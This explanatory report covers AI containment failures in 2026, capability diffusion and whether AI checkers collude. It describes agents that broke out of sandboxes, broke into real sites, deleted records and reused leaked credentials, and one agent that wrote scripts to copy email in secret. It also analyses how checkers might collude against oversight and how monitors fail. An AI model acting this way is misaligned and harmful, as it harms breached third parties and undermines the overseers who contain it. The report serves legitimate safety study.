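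OpenAI (2026) gave more detail about its model's part in a statement on 4 August. Sol opened accounts with outside companies and reused an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. It also put attack code on the public internet, though the set-up did not work. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do, but no technical barrier enforced that limit.

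Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in its test gave them access. The fictional target of one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found credentials that it used to operate the site. OpenAI says that the model only had to exploit a basic security flaw.

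Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, and Hindustan Times attributes all of them to evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information after it had tried and failed to abort. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and real systems installed it.

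A better sandbox would have prevented mistakes of this kind only if somebody had also checked that it was switched on. These mistakes are easier to prevent than the July attack, since a tester can confirm before each run that a machine is offline. But the cases also show that telling a model during a test that nothing is real makes a mistaken connection more dangerous, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back.

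Other developers' systems have also reportedly caused breaches. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta found its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models had caused breaches. Neither report gives the circumstances, so these cases don't show how well the companies' barriers worked.

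### The second failure at OpenAI

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a task that involved searching for information, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to another company's public chatbot, including one in which it asked for the capital of France.

The harm was trivial, but Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. The incident falls between the two kinds of failure. Reuters called the gap a configuration error, but this agent had to find a way through a barrier OpenAI had set up to stop it, whereas Irregular's models were simply online.

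The monitoring worked this time. The Straits Times reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) puts the delay at 2.5 hours, about five times what OpenAI's own rules allowed. Under those rules, published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

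Agents can do a lot in two hours. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice a problem from days to minutes, but an alert is of limited use if nobody can quickly stop the run.

OpenAI stopped all training that involved tools for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. It used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes, and they succeeded. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by the Indian news agency ANI that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. These let the agents leave sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were not supposed to contact.

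After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and barred the models from the internet. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a very persistent agent could find a route that is harder to exploit.

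One of the flaws was in a data-compression tool that much web software uses. The tool's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger. Until then, installing the latest release would not have protected OpenAI. A sandbox made partly of public software has that software's weaknesses, and its owner may be the first to discover them.

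On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another attempt by an internal research model to reach the internet. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so the incident was a sign of bad behaviour more than a failure of containment.

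All this is strong evidence against the sandboxes that AI companies found convenient to use, but much weaker evidence against strict isolation, because none of these escapes was from a machine physically cut off from every network. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggests something close to that. She told Gold, in *What went wrong*, that engineers who now run tests through the cloud might have to fly to a data centre and plug in to the network there. That could work for a week of hacking tests. It would be far harder for agents that do a large part of a company's research every day, and those are the systems whose containment matters most here.

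### What tighter containment costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most precise figure for the compute that monitoring requires, roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to run the monitored models. The share varies a good deal with the kind of work. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the whole sequence of actions.

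If each agent needs 20 per cent more compute, a developer with a fixed number of chips for running agents can run a sixth fewer of them. This loss seems tolerable, because a company that AI has sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic would probably keep most of the gain.

Delays were more expensive, though OpenAI gives no sum for the "great cost and delays to frontier research" it describes. In late July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

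The two-week pause and the 11-day pause add up to 25 days, about a seventh of a six-month lead. The real loss could be smaller, because some research continued, or larger, because the biggest run waited longer than two weeks. It also depends on whether competitors paused too, because the order of the leading companies hardly changes when they all stop for similar periods. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

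A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to skip security controls unless their competitors have them too. System containment can therefore work against capability containment, because a developer that takes more care over its sandboxes gives less careful rivals time to catch up. It may soon share the frontier with companies that contain their systems badly.

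### Undetected escapes and missing weights

Nobody outside the companies knows how many escapes there have been. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. The number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

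OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but one incident can affect many organisations. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The centre tracks incidents that people report, so its figure will rise when the subject is in the news, even if AI systems behave no worse.

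Companies also choose what to disclose and when. TechRadar reports that OpenAI waited weeks before revealing that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and that OpenAI says the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. UK AISI's figures are unusually informative because they include the number of runs. Without that number, readers could not tell whether eighty losses of control, for example, had occurred in a thousand tests or ten million.

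The cases that came to light were also easy to notice, because agents crashed a service, set off alarms or broke into a company whose staff were watching. It is somewhat uncertain whether OpenAI's agents have stayed contained even since the company improved its monitoring. Kahn writes that the research group Transluce claimed an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

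Outsiders could estimate how many cases went undetected if two groups searched the same records separately. Suppose a company found 80 incidents and an independent group found 20, of which 16 were already on the company's list. The company would have caught 80 per cent of the group's cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, the true total would be about 100. The estimate would be too low if some incidents, such as well-hidden escapes, were hard for everybody to find, but it would still be more useful than either list alone.

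It is also unclear whether any model weights left a developer during these incidents. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models behind the July attack and locked down their weights, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. These steps made later copying harder, but they don't rule out that a copy left earlier. The agents controlled a research cluster, but this did not necessarily give them access to the weights, which developers normally keep on separate servers. A frontier model's weights are also very large, so a copy being sent out would be conspicuous to anyone measuring the traffic.

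Even if no weights left, OpenAI expects these abilities to spread. It wrote in August that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

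## How fast capabilities reach other developers

OpenAI expected many other developers to match the models behind the Hugging Face attack soon. The leading companies can contain a capability for most practical purposes if others take three years to match it, but can only delay its spread if others take three months. How long this takes depends on how the capability gets from one developer to another, and most of the routes don't involve a break-in.

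### Papers, people and rediscovery

Capabilities spread most easily through publication. Researchers at Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later. Companies now disclose much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

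Knowledge that companies no longer publish can still leave with their staff. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. The best-known case is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded in 2021. It released a competing model two years later. Researchers who leave can't take the model weights, but they know which ideas worked and which expensive ones failed.

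A rival can also work out a method for itself, as when OpenAI and Google separately reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Once a company knows from a competitor's success that a problem can be solved, it can invest in the problem with less fear of wasting money, even if it knows nothing about the method. Hiding a result therefore protects a lead better than hiding only the method.

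### Distillation and its numbers

Distillation lets a developer that is behind acquire an ability without being told how it works. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which it does not sell in China. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven and gave figures for five of them.

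| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| Sum | About 16.6 million | About 190 million |

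The February figures agree with Anthropic's stated total of more than 16 million. Alibaba's figure is consistent with its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, because 151 million over three months averages about 1.6 million a day. The September sum is more than 11 times the February one, but the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so distillation did not necessarily grow elevenfold.

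Anthropic made these attributions itself, and other companies corroborated some of the February cases. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

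The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability these developers gained from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Some of that traffic may only have served customers, because Anthropic reports that Moonshot saved at least part of it but does not say how much. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But a student model can learn a lot from a few thousand good examples, and Anthropic's own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these developers used.

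Just Security, a law and policy journal, asks exactly how much capability the February campaigns transferred. American security agencies sound more confident, describing distillation in a joint advisory reported by CyberScoop as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on extraction and is therefore not evidence that American chip controls have failed. That may be true, but Anthropic supports those controls and sells the model that others are copying, so it has two reasons to consider distillation important.

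Developers that distill other companies' models can start collecting a new model's answers almost as soon as it is released. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The developer still has to train its own model on the answers.

Banning accounts has had limited success. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to another group. Anthropic now also makes Claude summarise its reasoning, which gives a student model less to imitate, and can ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) doubted that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

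Restricting access seems to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, a public model with strong safeguards in that field, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A developer can therefore protect its own model, but other developers can still learn from any strong model with weaker protection.

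### Released weights and stolen weights

An open-weight release makes extraction unnecessary. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released them under its own licence, which lets other companies run the model on their machines. Other developers can build on open weights, as Cognition did for its coding model.

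Safeguards do not spread as easily as capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test.

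Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom to change it. The clearest public case of weights spreading without the developer's permission was the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Mahmood listed theft and espionage alongside distillation as ways for China to obtain American AI. Distillation makes theft less necessary because it gives a trailing developer part of a model's ability at much lower risk. But a thief gets all of that ability, and can take a model that its developer has never released.

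To prevent theft, developers can give fewer people access to the weights, encrypt them everywhere except on the chips that run the model, and limit how fast data can leave the servers. The last measure works because a model is much larger than its answers. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and its servers can send out at most a megabyte a second, copying the model takes more than 11 days. The same connection can carry well over 100,000 words of answers a second, so customers would hardly notice the limit.

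The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or an intruder with administrator's rights from removing it. OpenAI's agents gained such rights over the company's package service in July. The limit is also harder to apply to research than to customer service, because researchers constantly move whole models between machines. A company that automates its research will have more agents working near the weights and more legitimate copying that could hide a theft.

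### The tools of automated research

The models that automate AI research are also products that other developers can use. Anthropic says that three Chinese competitors used Claude for the kind of work it does at Anthropic. Alibaba used it to build training environments, develop its internal infrastructure and study new model architectures. Zhipu used it to grade outputs and filter training data. SenseTime used it to write distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

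Developers who use an open-weight model don't need an account with any provider. They can connect it to free scaffolding such as OpenCode and run as many agents as their chips allow. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

As these tools spread, a leader gains less from the research feedback loop. Suppose the leader's private model doubles the pace of its research, while the best public model makes a follower's research 50 per cent faster. The leader then moves only a third faster than the follower. If the follower had no such tool, the leader would move twice as fast.

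### Why cheaper training does not remove the leader

Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can spread widely while the same companies stay in front. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that much training. The two steps combine into one function:

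performance = *f*(*i*)

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new abilities first (the performance effect).

The fall in cost can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For a capability that costs $100 million to train today, the time until it costs less depends on how many times more efficient training becomes each year:

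| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The threefold rate is close to the Epoch AI estimate for language models that Forethought uses, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The estimate's confidence interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. These figures don't include gains from hardware getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would raise the central figure to fourfold and the range to roughly 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold.

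A sixfold yearly rate is therefore possible but on the high side. The sixteenfold rate is hypothetical. It is what a fourfold rate would become if automated research doubled the pace of progress. One historical example fits the lowest rate well. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would imply that the cost fell a little over threefold a year.

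Falling costs also help the leader. At any of these rates, by the time the capability costs $1 million, a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Leaders have also doubled their budgets about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues, which puts followers further behind. But a leader's advantage can disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Once a program reads handwriting almost perfectly, more computing doesn't improve it, and everyone else eventually catches up.

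We can also use the model to estimate how far a developer with a smaller budget should trail the leader. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about two years behind. To be only four months behind, it would need about 70 per cent of the leader's budget. Followers that spend much less than that but are only a few months behind must have gained part of their ability in some other way, such as distillation, copying or better ideas of their own.

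### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses these scores to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In 2026 the lag was about four months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models only on hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

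On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models now lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

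The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for hacking but found a longer lag overall. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That comparison is less flattering than the one with Claude Opus 4.8 that people in Silicon Valley were making in June. CAISI scores models on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91 per cent.

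The leading closed developers are closer together. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Such a count can exaggerate the movement, because a small error can put the wrong model first when two score almost the same. Even so, it makes it unlikely that any company had a long lead in public models.

### One simulated attack

UK AISI has tested several generations of models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has deliberate weaknesses and no staff defending it, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

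In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to UK AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. In July, Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and appears to have been the first open-weight model to do so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* compares it with other models.

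| Model | Release or announcement | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models in the July comparison | – | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The first complete attack by an open-weight model came about 100 days after the first by a closed model. This measure understates the gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, a difference that could easily occur between equally good models, but Kimi K3 also completed five fewer steps on average. By July the best American models were finishing the attack most of the time. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the latest frontier models, both on this attack and at developing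 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

### What the figures leave out

All these measurements start when a developer releases or announces a model. Anthropic had already used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when it announced the model. Kimi K3's first complete attack came nearly five months after that use began, although the early version may not have been able to finish the attack. Moonshot also had Kimi K3 to itself for some time before July. The true lag is longer than the public one whenever the leader keeps its models private for longer than the follower does.

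Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders find it hard to correct for this because a model used only internally produces none of the user reports, press coverage or competitors' tests that a public model attracts. One federal bill they examine would let American regulators demand a company's code and weights, but the regulators would first have to know which company to investigate.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies publish benchmark scores for each major internal update, or at least every 90 days. It also suggests disclosing what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal-only models. A rising share would suggest that the company was relying on abilities the public did not have. But if the lag is about four months, most of it will have passed by the time a company reports three-month-old results.

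Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models trained on a stronger model's answers. These models get good at the kinds of task those answers cover, and developers tend to collect answers on the same popular skills that benchmarks test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. He bases this on UK AISI's finding that the gap between the two was wider for long attacks than for short tasks.

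Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 did much better than GLM-5.2 on a set of long challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved, but had no verified success on a harder set. This doesn't prove that distillation is the cause. A model may also stall because its developer could afford less training on long tasks, and UK AISI cannot tell from these runs whether a model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

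Using a model also requires enough chips to run it, but the cost is low enough that this hardly limits an attacker. UK AISI estimates that one long run at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the older Claude models they resembled. A thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000.

Automated research differs from hacking because a company benefits from running as many good AI researchers as it can. A follower with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies and test far fewer ideas. In Drexler's terms, diffusion reduces the leader's efficiency advantage but not its share of the world's computing. Hacking skills can therefore spread almost completely while research capacity stays concentrated in a few companies.

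### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag for public models on short tasks has probably shrunk. UK AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The decline is modest, and the two hacking ranges overlap. Recent estimates from Epoch AI, UK AISI and CAISI all lie between four and seven months, so the lag in 2026 can fairly be described as steady at about half a year or a little less.

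The evidence from longer tasks is less favourable to developers trying to catch up. UK AISI based its estimate on open models that had caught up with closed models from before April, and warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 was the first serious test of this, and it only partly matched them.

The leading companies' lead may well be growing when their private models are counted. Companies have begun to withhold their models' most dangerous abilities, which makes those abilities harder for others to distil, and METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. When progress is faster, a follower can also stay the same number of months behind but fall further behind in ability. None of this is certain, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

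Outsiders can at least measure the lag between Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps on "The Last Ones" in April, and the first open-weight model to do the same. Kimi K3 had not done so in late July, so the lag was already more than three months by this measure.

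## Whether AI systems of similar ability check one another

Once several developers have AI of roughly equal ability, people can use one system to check another. One model might look for faults in a plan that another proposed, while a third monitors the agents that carry it out. This works only if the checkers notice faults and report them. A checker might not report a fault because it is colluding with the system it checks, or it might miss the fault because both systems have the same blind spot. Drexler wrote mostly about collusion, but most experiments so far measure shared blind spots.

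### Why collusion might be fragile

In section 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler considers superintelligent oracles, which only answer questions. People would like to ask one how to make AI safe, but it might give a deceptive answer that serves its own goals. They could ask other oracles to check the answer, but the usual objection is that these would join in the deception, so twenty untrustworthy systems would be no safer than one. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this without making any single system trustworthy, as long as they control what information each one receives. He later republished the section, with comments from 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

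According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do. It is easier still if the scheme can succeed even if a few systems refuse, and if every system knows that these conditions hold. He proposes instead using many systems with different knowledge and conflicting aims, which communicate through a few narrow channels, make each decision only once and know little about their wider situation.

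He expects good engineering to lead to this arrangement anyway. Someone who wants a reliable answer will have several systems compete to propose one and several others criticise the proposals. Limiting the connections between components avoids unwanted dependencies. A developer that wants stable results will use models that don't change from one problem to the next, so they have no record of earlier dealings.

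That lack of memory matters because repeated dealings sustain a lot of cooperation among people who don't trust each other. Two suppliers who agree to keep prices high can punish each other's cheating the following month. A system that will never deal with its partner again can't be punished this way.

One honest critic may also be enough to expose a deception. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, all ten keep quiet only about 35 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same information, they may all keep quiet 90 per cent of the time.

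People who read the criticism still have to work out which critics are honest. When nine critics approve a plan and one objects, a person who cannot follow the plan may dismiss the objection as a false alarm. Drexler's scheme is much more convincing when the objector can point to something people can check, such as a mistake in a proof or a line of code that sends data to the wrong place.

### Why very capable systems might cooperate anyway

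Drexler restated his argument in 2022, and Yudkowsky replied with the standard objection. He thought it arrogant for the people in charge to expect 20 much cleverer systems to betray one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. Each system could predict what the others would do and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return, even if they had never dealt with one another before.

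A simple game shows how this could work. Two critics have found the same flaw, and each has some goal that hiding it would serve. Each gets 3 points if both hide the flaw and 1 point if both report it. If only one reports it, that critic gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other critic does, reporting pays better. But suppose each critic expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability *q*. Hiding the flaw is then worth 3*q* on average, and reporting it is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so hiding is better when

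*q* > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

For two copies of a model with the same information, *q* is close to 1. It could be far lower for two systems with different training, information and aims. Removing memory therefore blocks one route to collusion, but similarity can open another. (Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of somebody else's, and nobody knows how a superintelligent system would reason about it.)

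Drexler replied that his opponents were making a claim about every possible arrangement of AI systems, whereas he needed only some arrangements to resist collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. The logic is correct, but a company has to know whether the systems it is running resist collusion. Yudkowsky accepted that such an arrangement could exist but doubted that developers could find one with present training methods, which produce models whose workings nobody understands.

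They were also discussing different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky was talking about minds with preferences, and Drexler about systems that perform particular tasks extremely well and may have no lasting goals to collude over. Drexler's example was language models, which developers train to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make these models pursue tasks over many steps, so the example fits his argument less well than it did.

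Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked what use this would be if stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences in the meantime. Yudkowsky also thought the checking itself was dangerous, because a system built to catch other systems deceiving people has to think about deception. He would rather build a system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem.

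Larger numbers may not make collusion harder. A larger conspiracy has more members who might give it away, but a larger group also makes it easier to assemble the minority needed for a coup, which is one reason dictators keep their inner circles small. Larger numbers support Drexler's argument only if collusion requires everyone to join. That is plausible for ten critics who all read the same plan, but much less so for ten thousand agents on a network, where a few hundred could do serious damage.

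### What a second checker adds

Systems that never cooperate can still fail together. Suppose two checkers each miss a proportion *p* of flaws. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The proportion that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each checker misses 10 per cent of flaws, the second one is worth much less as the correlation rises:

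| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if no checker can detect about 5.3 per cent of flaws and each checker independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. A hundred checkers would then still miss 5.3 per cent. If flaws instead vary gradually from easy to hard to detect, more checkers help. In one standard model of this (a beta distribution), ten checkers miss about 1.3 per cent, which is still more than two independent checkers would miss.

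These figures are averages over accidental flaws. A system that hides a flaw on purpose can look for a place where the checkers are weak. If the checkers are copies of itself, it can first test whether it would notice the flaw there.

However, a company choosing a second checker has to weigh how good it is against how different it is from the first. Two checkers that each miss 5 per cent of flaws, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 2.6 per cent, while two independent checkers that each miss 20 per cent together miss 4 per cent.

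### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models err independently, using results from two public leaderboards. One had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway, so the researchers considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

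On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed on 42 per cent of these questions, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed on 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably agree on those too. The agreement rate also differs from *ρ* because it leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. It still matters a good deal for any check that compares answers, because a checker that makes the same mistake as another model will approve that mistake.

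Sharing a developer or a base architecture increased agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points on the first leaderboard. Even after allowing for such links, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one pair of models, from Google and the software company Writer. The two gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

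Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigned to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and an unusual network design did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

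The researchers also had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a much larger model from Meta correct on 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Meta model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

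The judges in Kim and colleagues' study overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A judge that relies on its own knowledge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. This makes it difficult to use today's model to check a more capable successor.

Where models do differ, the differences can help one learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Average accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent, and the strong models gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The link between different mistakes and larger gains is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make one model less like another without also changing its ability.

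Both studies are from 2025, and the models in them are much weaker than today's. If the trend has continued, the leading models of 2026 make mistakes that are even more alike. But an agent that works for hours can go wrong in ways a quiz does not test, such as forgetting a restriction or misreading the purpose of a task. Similar quiz answers are therefore only a rough guide to how well one agent would catch another's errors.

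### Harm that nobody intends

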